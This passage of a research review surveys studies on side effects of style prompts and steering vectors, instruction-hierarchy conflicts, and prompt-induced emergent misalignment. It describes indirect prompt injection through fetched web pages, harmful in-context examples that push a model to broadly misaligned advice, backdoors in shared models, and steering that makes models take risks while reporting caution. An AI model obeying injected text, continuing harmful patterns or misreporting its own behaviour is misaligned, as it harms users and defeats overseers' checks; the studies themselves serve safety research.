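The averages hide large differences between models. Style words had only weak effects on GPT-5-mini in practical requests, while Qwen3-8B showed strong side effects in both practical requests and small talk. When Llama-3 was told to be impartial, it scored higher on all the other styles in practical requests but lower on most of them in small talk. A developer therefore can't assume that a side effect listed in the table will appear in a different model.

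### Trying to get the lost style back

Cho and colleagues then picked five pairs of styles in which asking for one had clearly weakened the other, and tried to restore the weakened style. They chose these pairs for their strong and surprising side effects, so the five are worse than typical. One repair named both styles in the prompt, as in "Please be concise and expert". The other added a steering vector for the weakened style. Each cell of the table gives two win rates against the neutral answer, first for the requested style and then for the weakened one.

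| Requested / lost style | Only the requested style in the prompt | Only the lost style in the prompt | Both in the prompt | Vector for the lost style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert (Llama-3) | 81% / 28% | 48% / 71% | 48% / 71% | 37% / 66% |
| Efficient / helpful (Llama-3) | 53% / 29% | 59% / 60% | 39% / 95% | 32% / 94% |
| Curious / empathetic (Llama-3) | 82% / 44% | 73% / 84% | 93% / 88% | 94% / 82% |
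| Engaging / impartial (Qwen3) | 98% / 30% | 25% / 79% | 99% / 48% | 95% / 47% |
| Polite / efficient (Qwen3) | 70% / 44% | 22% / 52% | 98% / 64% | 96% / 46% |

Both repairs restored expertise but made the responses less concise. The win rate for conciseness fell from 81% to 48% with the two-word prompt and to 37% with the vector. The two-word prompt also scored almost exactly the same as "Please be expert" on its own, as if the word "concise" had no effect. Reversing the order of the two words did not remove the trade-off.

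The repair worked much better for curiosity and empathy. "Curious" alone had made Llama-3's answers less empathetic than its neutral ones. With both words in the prompt, its answers beat the neutral ones 93% of the time on curiosity and 88% on empathy, and both results were better than either word achieved alone. This is perhaps because a sympathetic question about someone's day is both curious and empathetic.

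These numbers call for some caution. Prompting Llama-3 with "helpful" alone made its answers more efficient than prompting it with "efficient" did (59% against 53%), so the second row had almost no intended effect to preserve. According to the pseudocode in the appendix, the repair prompts also began with "You are a helpful assistant", unlike the single-style prompts. This might explain some of the odder gains, such as helpfulness rising from 60% to 95% when the prompt also asked for efficiency.

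The paper is inconsistent about which prompt the model received during the steering repair. The main text says that the steered model still had the instruction to be concise, but the pseudocode gives it a neutral prompt. If the pseudocode is right, the last column shows the effect of the vector alone, and the fall in conciseness to 37% is weak evidence about how well the two styles combine. The fourth row suggests that the instruction was there, because asking only for impartiality made Qwen3's answers much less engaging, yet the answers steered towards impartiality won 95% of the comparisons on engagement. In either case, the researchers added the vector at full strength, at whichever of three candidate layers best produced the lost style. They did not try lower strengths, which might have restored some expertise while keeping more of the brevity.

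### Length, judges and the meanings of words

Differences in length could explain much of the table if the judge favours longer answers. Concise and efficient answers were longer than the neutral answer in only about a fifth of comparisons, while engaging answers were longer in about three quarters. Longer answers generally scored higher on social styles such as friendliness and empathy. Such a bias could also explain why "expert" answers seemed more efficient, since they were usually longer than the neutral ones. Cho and colleagues instead explain this result by saying that an answer can be efficient if it packs in a lot of information.

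"Concise" and "efficient" shortened answers about equally often, but "concise" reduced helpfulness more, so the judge may have been responding to more than length. This isn't conclusive, because the win rate for length measures only how often an answer was longer, and the concise answers may have been shorter by a wider margin. A cleaner experiment would ask for the same number of words in both prompts and add or omit the style word.

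Some of the trade-offs, such as brevity against detail, follow from the meanings of the words, but expertise is a harder case. One of the test messages asks who was the first man on the moon, and "Neil Armstrong" is a complete answer that an expert might give. The judge would probably still rate a neutral answer that adds the date and the mission as more expert, because it displays more knowledge. When someone asks whether a seat is taken, it isn't clear what an expert answer would be, but the judge still had to choose one.

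The one-way effects are evidence against explaining the results purely by the definitions of the words. If efficiency and expertise excluded each other by definition, asking for either should reduce the other, but asking for expertise increased efficiency. A word can also mean different things in a prompt and in a question to a judge, however. A model may respond to "be efficient" by writing shorter answers, while the judge may rate efficiency by how informative each sentence is. In that case, a more specific instruction might solve the problem, and the developer need not assume that the model's representations of the two traits overlap.

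### The cost of asking for an expert

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off in the other direction, by asking for expertise and measuring the effect on other qualities. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered each without a role, with a one-sentence role such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", and with a more detailed role that software picked from a collection of 38. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

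| Prompt | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| One-sentence role | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role (better of two selection methods) | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

Roles added depth and reduced clarity, and the two changes roughly cancelled, so the last column shows almost no effect. Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology, so some of the lost clarity comes from following that instruction. The one-sentence role is the fairer test, and it produced a smaller version of the same trade-off. It also lowered the safety score slightly, whereas the detailed role raised it.

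Detailed roles made answers longer, with more caveats and jargon. On questions that asked for advice, they raised the average score slightly, from 4.38 to 4.40. On questions that asked for an explanation, they lowered it from 4.44 to 4.32, and the answers became less direct and less readable. These are small differences from a single judge and a single, fairly weak model. Still, they show that a judge can rate longer answers as deeper but less clear, rather than rewarding length on every quality.

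### When the prompt contains two instructions

Llama-3 seems to have dropped "concise" from "concise and expert", which is an example of a more general pattern. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models system prompts that combined two opposing roles, such as a buyer and a seller, without saying which took priority. When asked directly whether both roles could be satisfied, the models answered no 72% of the time. When given an ordinary task under the same prompts, they pointed out the conflict in only 22% of answers, and 42% of answers contained no hint of it.

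Most answers settled the conflict without telling the user. In 45% of them, the model followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of those still favored one role. The balance varied by pair. With the buyer and the seller, 48% of answers took the buyer's side and 14% the seller's. An LLM judge made these classifications. For the pair that set a number-heavy style against plain language, the researchers also counted digits and found far fewer than in answers from a model given only the number-heavy role.

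The experiment also tested sensitivity to wording by comparing three ways of assigning both roles: as one combined role ("both A and B"), as two separate roles, and as a description that merged the traits without naming the roles. The researchers measured the share of answers that would have to change category (one-sided, compromise, separate treatment and so on) to turn one set of results into another. This share averaged 28% between the three framings, but was 3% between four versions of the first framing that differed only in the linking phrase. The structure of the request therefore affected these models' answers much more than small changes of phrasing did. Separate roles led to more answers that dealt with each role in turn, while merged traits led to more answers that followed only one role. "Please be concise and expert" resembles the merged version, which may be why one of its words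 had so little effect.

The framing had much less influence on which side the answers favoured overall. A developer who rewords a prompt until the answers look balanced may therefore leave the underlying preference in place.

### When the user contradicts the system prompt

Developers normally intend the system prompt to override the user. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in six models from 2024, using conflicts simple enough for a program to score. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. The models obeyed a rule 75–91% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When two rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule in anywhere from 10% of answers (Qwen2.5-7B) to 46% (GPT-4o mini). Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system rule raised its figure from 47%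 to 64% on the simpler prompts. The models also had strong preferences of their own. For instance, all six favoured lowercase over capitals when the prompt gave neither rule priority.

Newer models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer, with rules about forbidden words, permitted topics, confidential data and tool use. When the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 85% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 did so 98% of the time. The average fell to 70% when the conflicting instruction was hidden in a web page or email that the model had fetched with a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every such attempt, but one large Qwen model resisted only 5% of the time.

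Rewording the system rule made a large difference in this benchmark too. On 99 shared scenarios, a plain statement of the rule held 78% of the time. Adding clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93%. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and the average fell to 85%. Answers now had to include that refusal to pass, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that more models broke the rule. The type of rule also mattered, with models respecting a ban on one particular tool 90% of the time but a ban on all tools only 53% of the time.

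The two benchmarks use different rules, so the rise from under 50% to 85% may overstate or understate the real progress. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with public weights on conflicts closer to those of Geng and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts, the same as in the earlier study, while the best model did so in 96%. When given only one rule, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time.

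Balp-Straffon and colleagues also put both rules in the user's message to measure the effect of the system prompt itself. Moving a rule from the user's message to the system prompt raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B but lowered it by 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The rules concerned format and style, so the results may not apply to safety rules, especially when an agent needs to break one to finish its task.

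### Narrow examples with broad effects

Examples in a prompt can also have side effects, and these can be more serious than the side effects of instructions described above. In *emergent misalignment*, a model picks up a narrow bad habit and starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers first observed this after further training on bad examples, and Afonin and colleagues later reported that examples in a prompt could cause it without any training. Their prompts placed harmful answers in a series of questions and responses that ended with an empty slot for the model's own response, so it was unclear whether the model was reacting to the harmful text or to the invitation to continue it.

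Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, separated the effect of harmful content from the effect of how it is presented. They showed a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sets of eight harmful answers that gave either reckless financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. One prompt presented the answers as earlier responses, with an empty slot at the end. Another presented the same answers as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 other questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer was coherent and misaligned.

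When the financial advice appeared as earlier responses, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when the same advice appeared as documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. Some of the 64 questions involve money or danger, but the result hardly changed on the 35 that involve neither (28.6% against 1.1% for finance). For example, when a user felt isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. Human raters who did not know which prompt had produced each answer found about the same rates, so this result depends less on an LLM judge than the results of the style studies do.

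The invitation to continue could also be an instruction. Adding an instruction to keep up the pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of the financial documents raised Gemini's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68%. The same instruction with safe advice of the same length produced none. Harmful text and an invitation to continue it were therefore both necessary. The 68% is less surprising than the 31%, because an instruction to keep the same attitude and decision rule is more or less a request for broad misbehaviour.

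The effect varied greatly between models. After the financial examples, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 11% of the time and Kimi K2.5 2% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 produced none, but each gave only 32 answers per condition, so the test could easily have missed a rate of a few percent. Gemini's rate was about 40% with two to eight financial examples and fell to 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. If Gemini treated each example as further evidence for a bad persona, the rate should have risen. Perhaps a long list of terrible advice is easier to recognise as an attack, but this test used only one set of examples, so it cannot separate the effect of their number from that of their content.

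A system prompt that described the harmful block as untrusted evidence stopped the effect. In four tests, prompts that explicitly asked the model to continue had produced misaligned answers 40–56% of the time. Adding the system prompt reduced this to zero in 105 answers per test. Liu and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

These results may mean that the model represents recklessness about money, sports and loneliness as a single trait, so that examples of one kind elicit all of them. They could also arise because reckless advice of different kinds tends to occur together in the training text, or because Gemini infers that the user wants more answers in the same spirit. In that last case, the model would be following an implied instruction to give reckless advice, as it would follow any other instruction.

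### Evidence from inside the models

Almost all the evidence in these studies comes from model outputs, so it concerns entangled behaviours rather than entangled representations. Two of the studies also examined activations, and both found that a direction in activation space can predict a behaviour without controlling it.

Liu and colleagues found a direction in gpt-oss-20B, a model with public weights, that marks the combination of harmful text and an instruction to continue it. They fitted the direction on finance prompts, and it also picked out this combination in new prompts about sports. But steering against it did not reliably prevent misalignment. The rate fell from 20% to between 12.5% and 19%, and at the highest strength the effect was no clearer than with random directions. Steering towards it did not cause misalignment. The two kinds of recklessness therefore share some internal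 sign, but there is no evidence that it produces the bad answers, and nobody has checked whether Gemini has anything similar.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success with Llama-3.1-8B. From the activation at the last token of the prompt, a simple formula predicted whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a formula given only which rules and phrasings the prompt contained. Three standard methods for finding a direction that separates the two outcomes gave very different results, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30. Steering with the direction that separated them best raised compliance with the system prompt only from 13% to 16% on the four conflicts they tested. Steering with the average of four directions, each fitted to one conflict, raised it to 53%.

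## Experiments on whether steering produces the intended change

Steering vectors built for the same purpose can differ greatly in effect, as the ones built by Balp-Straffon and colleagues did. Even a single vector can have very different effects on different inputs, and averaging over many inputs hides this variation.

### One vector, opposite effects

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a persona or an attitude, such as whether the model believes that humans are watching it. For each set, they built a difference-of-means vector and added it at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. They tested two models that are now old, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.

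Before a model turns its preferences into probabilities, it gives each possible next token a numerical score. For each question, Tan and colleagues computed

m(α) = score of the answer that shows the trait − score of the other answer

and fitted a straight line to m across the seven strengths. They call the slope of this line *steerability*. With a slope of 1, each unit of steering strength multiplies the odds of the trait answer by about 2.7. With a negative slope, steering towards the trait makes the trait answer less likely.

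The slopes varied widely within every set of questions, and in several sets nearly half were negative, meaning that steering backfired. An average can hide this. If 60% of questions have a slope of 1 and 40% have a slope of −0.5, the average is 0.4, which looks like a modest success.

The answer format partly explained the variation in slopes. Tan and colleagues had shuffled the letters so that the trait answer was A in half of the questions and B in the other half, which should prevent a vector from simply representing a letter. The vectors still worked better when the trait answer had one particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No", and the favoured letter differed between sets. These biases explained much of the variation in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others.

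A vector that only favoured the letter B would have a positive slope on the half of the questions where B is the trait answer and a negative slope on the other half. To favour the trait answer every time, the same vector has to favour A on some questions and B on others, so its effect must depend on what the model has read. The later layers have to produce this dependence, and they may not do so equally well for every question.

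Tan and colleagues also built steering vectors under one prompt and applied them under others that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Behaviours that steered well under the original prompt usually steered well under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer tended to be worse when the new prompt greatly changed the model's unsteered answers. This relationship was weak, but it is still inconvenient because developers mostly steer models towards things they don't normally do.

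### When the examples agree on a direction

If steering worked well on a set of questions in Llama, it usually worked well on that set in Qwen too (the correlation was 0.77), so the differences between sets probably have more to do with the behaviours or the questions than with either model. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the activations, using 36 sets of questions of the same kind and the smaller Llama 2 chat model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% in the best set to 50% in the worst.

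A difference of means is the average of many individual differences, one for each question. Braun and colleagues measured how closely the individual differences agree with this average. If all the differences have the same length and any two typically have a cosine similarity of c, then with many questions the average has a cosine similarity of about √c with a typical difference and is only about √c times as long. When c is 0.81, this similarity is 0.9 and the average describes a typical difference well, but when c is 0.04, it is only 0.2 and the average describes hardly any of the differences.

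In sets where the differences agreed more, steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way. The larger effect is partly due to vector length, since scattered differences produce a shorter vector and the researchers added the vectors without rescaling them. The share of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence, because lengthening a vector shouldn't by itself reverse its effect.

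The other predictor was how well activations with the trait separate from those without it. Sets with better separation were easier to steer. To measure separation, each example is given a position along the line through the two classes' average activations. The *discriminability index* d′ is the distance between the two averages divided by the typical spread of positions around each. If the positions follow bell curves, about 2% of examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ is 4, and 31% do when d′ is 1. The two predictors also correlated with each other, so they may reflect the same property.

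*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a thesis from the same project, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a possibility Tan and colleagues had raised, that questions sharing a label may test several different things. If a set about seeking power asked about money, votes and secrets, the activation differences would point in different directions even if the model had a clean direction for each topic. In either case, more examples wouldn't make the vector more useful, because the average had already settled. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors built from different random samples had cosine similarities above 0.99.

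Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict the finding about separation. Across 50 behaviours, the correlation between the separation of the examples and steering success was −0.05. But they used the raw distance between the averages without dividing by the spread, and a distance of 10 means little if individual examples vary by 20. They also describe the measure inconsistently, as a distance between activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another. Another difference is that they scored written answers, whereas Braun and colleagues compared the scores of two answer tokens. The geometric predictors therefore still look sensible as a quick check before steering, but the evidence for them comes from multiple-choice questions and one old model.

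### Differences between behaviours and between models

Bas and Novak tested steering on 50 behaviours of five types: personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as a pirate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and points of style such as double spacing. For each behaviour, they built a vector from five prompts that encouraged it and five that did not, paired with 20 questions. They added the vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the answers showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100.

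Steering scored 90.8 on average for personality traits, 71.3 for misaligned behaviours, 67.1 for stock characters and 51.4 for public figures. The model scored 89.1 when prompted to imitate public figures, so it had the necessary knowledge. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but can't retrieve the facts needed to sound like a specific person, such as Marie Curie.

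This is plausible, but the paper's experiments only partly support it. In tests at different steering strengths, stock characters and points of style reached the highest scores and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of their ranking in the main comparison. Only the poor result for public figures appears in both. Using a single layer may also have put some behaviours at a disadvantage.

As steering strength increased, trait scores rose, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, much as the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts. The answers became less coherent and less relevant across the whole range of strengths. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 over all steered answers, so an answer with a high trait score was not always usable. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before answer quality collapsed.

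Differences between models can be just as large. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It studied methods that replace worked examples in a prompt, rather than difference-of-means vectors for traits. A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples, such as pairs of opposites. Adding this vector to the model's activations should make it produce opposites without examples. A *task vector* is an activation from a prompt with examples that replaces the corresponding activation in a prompt without them.

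Da Silva and colleagues compared the accuracy of steered models with the accuracy of the same models when given five examples. With the original settings, function vectors recovered at least 90% of the five-example accuracy in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over layers, strengths and attention heads raised this share to 52%, but even that figure is optimistic because the search kept the best result for each combination. Task vectors reached the 90% threshold in 35% of combinations. The best layer varied widely, and no feature of the models' design accounted for the differences.

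Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last, rather than adding a vector. Its inventors had reported results only for the first Llama family. On one measure of truthfulness, it raised the score of the smallest of those models from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models that Da Silva's team tried, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another. The agreement between Llama and Qwen in the earlier study may mean that difference-of-means vectors work more consistently across models, but that study compared only two.

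### What a model says about itself and what it does

Many of the questions used by Tan, Braun and their colleagues ask a model what it believes or what it would say. Steering could change a model's answers to these questions without changing its behavior. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by measuring reported and actual risk-taking under the same steering vectors.

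Two games from psychology measured behaviour. In one, the player turns over cards for points and risks hitting a losing card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon for money and loses the money if the balloon bursts. Self-reports came from a questionnaire about risky activities and a general personality questionnaire. The researchers steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers.

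The vectors came from four kinds of source. The table gives the median difference between steering towards risk and steering away from it, measured in standard deviations of the same difference for random vectors. The researchers counted an average effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the average for random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
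|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk questionnaire), 6.9 (personality questionnaire) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who like risk | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The two kinds of description had no reliable effect on behaviour in any of the 40 combinations of method, model and game, but they changed self-report in 31. Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taker made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't reliably make them play that way. Raising the steering strength didn't change this.

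Vectors built from the model's own choices did the reverse, but they kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. They seem to capture how the model plays a specific card or balloon-pumping game rather than a general willingness to take risks.

Vectors built from instructions affected both, so they seem to capture the general direction a developer would want. But much of their effect on behaviour came from words about quantity, because taking a risk in these games means choosing a larger number. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts and removed them from the vectors. The instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, which was indistinguishable from the effect of random vectors at every strength. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%. This control may slightly understate the effect of the instruction vectors, because a genuine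 risk-taker would also choose large numbers in these games.

The directions that moved behaviour and those that moved self-report were close to orthogonal. When the researchers removed from each behaviour vector everything it shared with the self-report vectors, it kept 92–97% of its effect. They could also combine the two kinds:

v = (1 − β)·B ± β·S

Here B is a direction that shifts behaviour, S is a direction that shifts self-report, and β sets the balance between them. The combined vector is then scaled to length one. Behaviour and self-report moved together in 91% of cases with a plus sign and, depending on the model, in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases with a minus sign, so a model could take more risks while describing itself as more cautious.

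These percentages reflect only the direction of each shift, not its size, so they don't show that most of the steered models became reckless while their questionnaire answers indicated caution. The games also consist of single decisions, and an agent working through a long task might behave differently. Still, a questionnaire is a poor way to check whether steering has made a model safer.

### Steering away a backdoor

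Switching off a *backdoor* is a safety application of steering with a clear criterion for success. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their refusal direction. Anyone who uploads such a model could also add a backdoor, and users would be unlikely to notice.

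Anthropic had earlier published evidence that a simple *probe*, which measures a model's activations along one direction, can detect backdoored models. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested whether steering along such a direction could also disable the backdoor. They built the direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post and tried it on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Random directions did just as well, and no single steering intervention disabled every backdoor in a model family while leaving the models usable.

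A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, so steering can have some effect on these backdoors. But a user who knew the trigger would hardly need the method. The probe direction failed in a similar way to the direction Liu and colleagues found for harmful examples, which marked dangerous prompts but didn't control the response. A direction in a backdoored model may well indicate that something is wrong, even though the rest of the network doesn't use that direction to produce the bad behaviour. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage that steering does to written answers.

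### One direction for four tasks

A vector that steers a model successfully may not represent the intended trait. The linear representation hypothesis supports the view that it does, and implies that adding more of a vector should give more of the same concept and that adding two vectors should give both concepts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a counterexample to each of these two rules.

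The first counterexample is a single vector v with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding v at each strength steers the model towards a different one of four tasks, and only that one. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. The second counterexample is two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent, with a penalty for deviating from the model's normal output.

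A few simple components are enough to make this possible. Let x be how far an activation extends along v, and suppose that a later layer computes

r(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2·max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

This function is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is zero again from x = 3 onwards. If r switches on a behaviour, the behaviour appears only at medium strength, and three similar functions with other thresholds could give the same direction three more meanings. Similarly, the sum of two vectors can have its own meaning. If x and y are each 1 when their vector is present and 0 otherwise, max(0, x + y − 1) is positive only when both vectors are present. Language models contain many thresholds of roughly this kind, although nobody designed them for this purpose.

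One objection to steering vectors trained by gradient descent is that they are unnatural. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers until the vector does something odd, just as imperceptible changes to an image can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, whereas a difference of means comes from activations the model produced. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and that vectors from gradient descent steer better and do less damage to the text. For the distinction to matter, the objection needs a precise definition of "natural" that can be shown to exclude the counterexamples.

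The reply succeeds against the claim that linearity is a general law, since one exception is enough to refute it. It is less persuasive to a developer who wants to know how often ordinary vectors have unexpected effects, because Hewitt searched specifically for vectors with strange properties and did not measure how common they are. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and in the experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, ordinary vectors had predictable effects over a moderate range of strengths. In practice, it is safer to test every strength and combination one plans to use than to extrapolate from a few.

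Natural directions could be defined as the vectors that neurons in feed-forward layers add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that these vectors steer models about as well as trained methods do, and that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. The model uses these directions in its own computation, but to answer Hewitt fully, they would also have to keep their meaning at different strengths and when added together.

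### Different vectors for one trait

Many different directions can produce the same trait. Braun and colleagues built steering vectors using seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions, some with worked examples and some with the answer already filled in. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet no kind of prompt clearly outperformed the others.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is unavoidable. For a small push, the change in the scores of all possible next tokens is approximately

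change in scores ≈ αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how the later layers respond to small changes in the activation. If the later layers ignore some direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0, and so J(v + v₀) = Jv. The vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and no test of the output can tell which of them is the "real" direction for the trait. If a network ignores the last of three numbers, for example, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 9) do exactly the same thing, although their cosine similarity is only 0.24.

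The algebra is correct, but it is less certain that real models have directions that have no effect at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions from the activations, which in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But even if activations seldom vary along a direction, the later layers may still respond when they do. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether directions with little variation also have no effect. The matrix J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect after one prompt may have an effect after another.

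Their experiments test the looser claim that quite different vectors produce about the same trait scores. They built vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in two small models, then added a random vector at right angles to each. They compared the results using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical variation among scores. The average was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and values below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

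Random directions overlap very little with any particular reading direction, so adding a random vector should leave the reading for formality almost unchanged, even if the network responded to every direction.

A comparison of two ways to construct a steering vector is more interesting, because neither vector was random. One was a difference of means, and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and Cohen's d for the difference in their scores stayed below 0.27. But this comparison is between the two vectors, not with the unsteered model, so the scores may be similar because neither vector had much effect.

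In a further test with new topics and genres, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on prompts like those used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy scoring, but their explanation is not very convincing because Cohen's d already divides by the variation in the scores. For some traits, the two vectors may have had different effects.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested whether vectors that steer for a concept contain the model's own direction for it. The test covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary as the reference. The matching dictionary entry was among the vector's top 20 components at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. Some of these failures may come from the dictionary, since its entries don't always match whole concepts. Even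 so, good steering doesn't seem to require the direction that an independent method would identify for the concept.

### Equal trait scores and unequal side effects

If many vectors can make a model's answers formal, the choice among them matters to a developer who only wants formality when the vectors differ in what else they change. Suppose the later layers use the first number of an activation to set formality and the second to set the tendency to refuse. Adding (4, 0, 0) or (4, −3, 0) raises formality equally, but (4, −3, 0) also weakens the tendency to refuse. A test that scores only formality can't detect this difference.

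Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements show how large the unseen differences can be. They compared the scores of all possible next tokens under a steering vector with the scores under the same vector plus a random orthogonal vector of equal length. Adding the random vector changed the scores by 54–105% as much as steering had. They emphasise that replacing the steering vector with an unrelated random one made an even bigger difference, but the outputs with and without the added vector were still hardly identical. Some of the change will never reach the text, because many of the affected tokens were too unlikely to appear anyway. The rest could include side effects that a classifier for formality would miss.

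Random additions are also a mild test because they usually have little effect on any one behaviour. Vectors built from different prompts differ systematically, for example in whether the prompts included instructions or examples, and these differences could correspond to something that affects the model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that their seven kinds of vector produced the intended behaviour about equally well, but they did not measure side effects. They recommend testing whether the vectors differ in how much they damage general abilities.

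The same freedom lets developers avoid some side effects. In the linear approximation, fixing a vector's effect on formality uses up one of 4,096 dimensions, and requiring 100 other readings to stay the same uses up at most 100 more. A vector that meets all these conditions exists unless the formality reading is a combination of the other hundred, but it may have to be longer. If the reading directions for formality and one other trait have length one and a cosine similarity of c, the shortest vector that raises formality by 1 without affecting the other trait has length 1/√(1 − c²). This is 1.05 for a similarity of 0.3 and 2.3 for a similarity of 0.9. Greater overlap between the traits therefore requires a longer vector, and the linear approximation stops being reliable when the vector is long enough.

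## Measurements of steering's side effects across many behaviours

Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours at once to find side effects that a test of one behaviour would miss. They steered each behaviour for which they had a working vector and recorded how the other 66 changed. They did this for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, producing a table of side effects for each model. The behaviours include empathy, humour, the use of analogies, writing tests for code, asking for clarification and refusing borderline requests.

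### Measuring one side effect

The researchers built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept a vector only if steering with it moved that behaviour's score in the intended direction, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. They also scored the behaviours they could not steer, so these could still show up as side effects of steering other behaviours.

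A prompt can reveal a side effect only if the affected behaviour could occur in the response. "Book me a flight" can test whether a model asks for missing details, but it is a poor test of whether the model withholds dangerous information. Ong and colleagues used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six groups: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, angry or upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent and picked five evenly spaced values from it. The model wrote four answers per prompt at each strength, and an LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. This produced about 128,000 answers per model.

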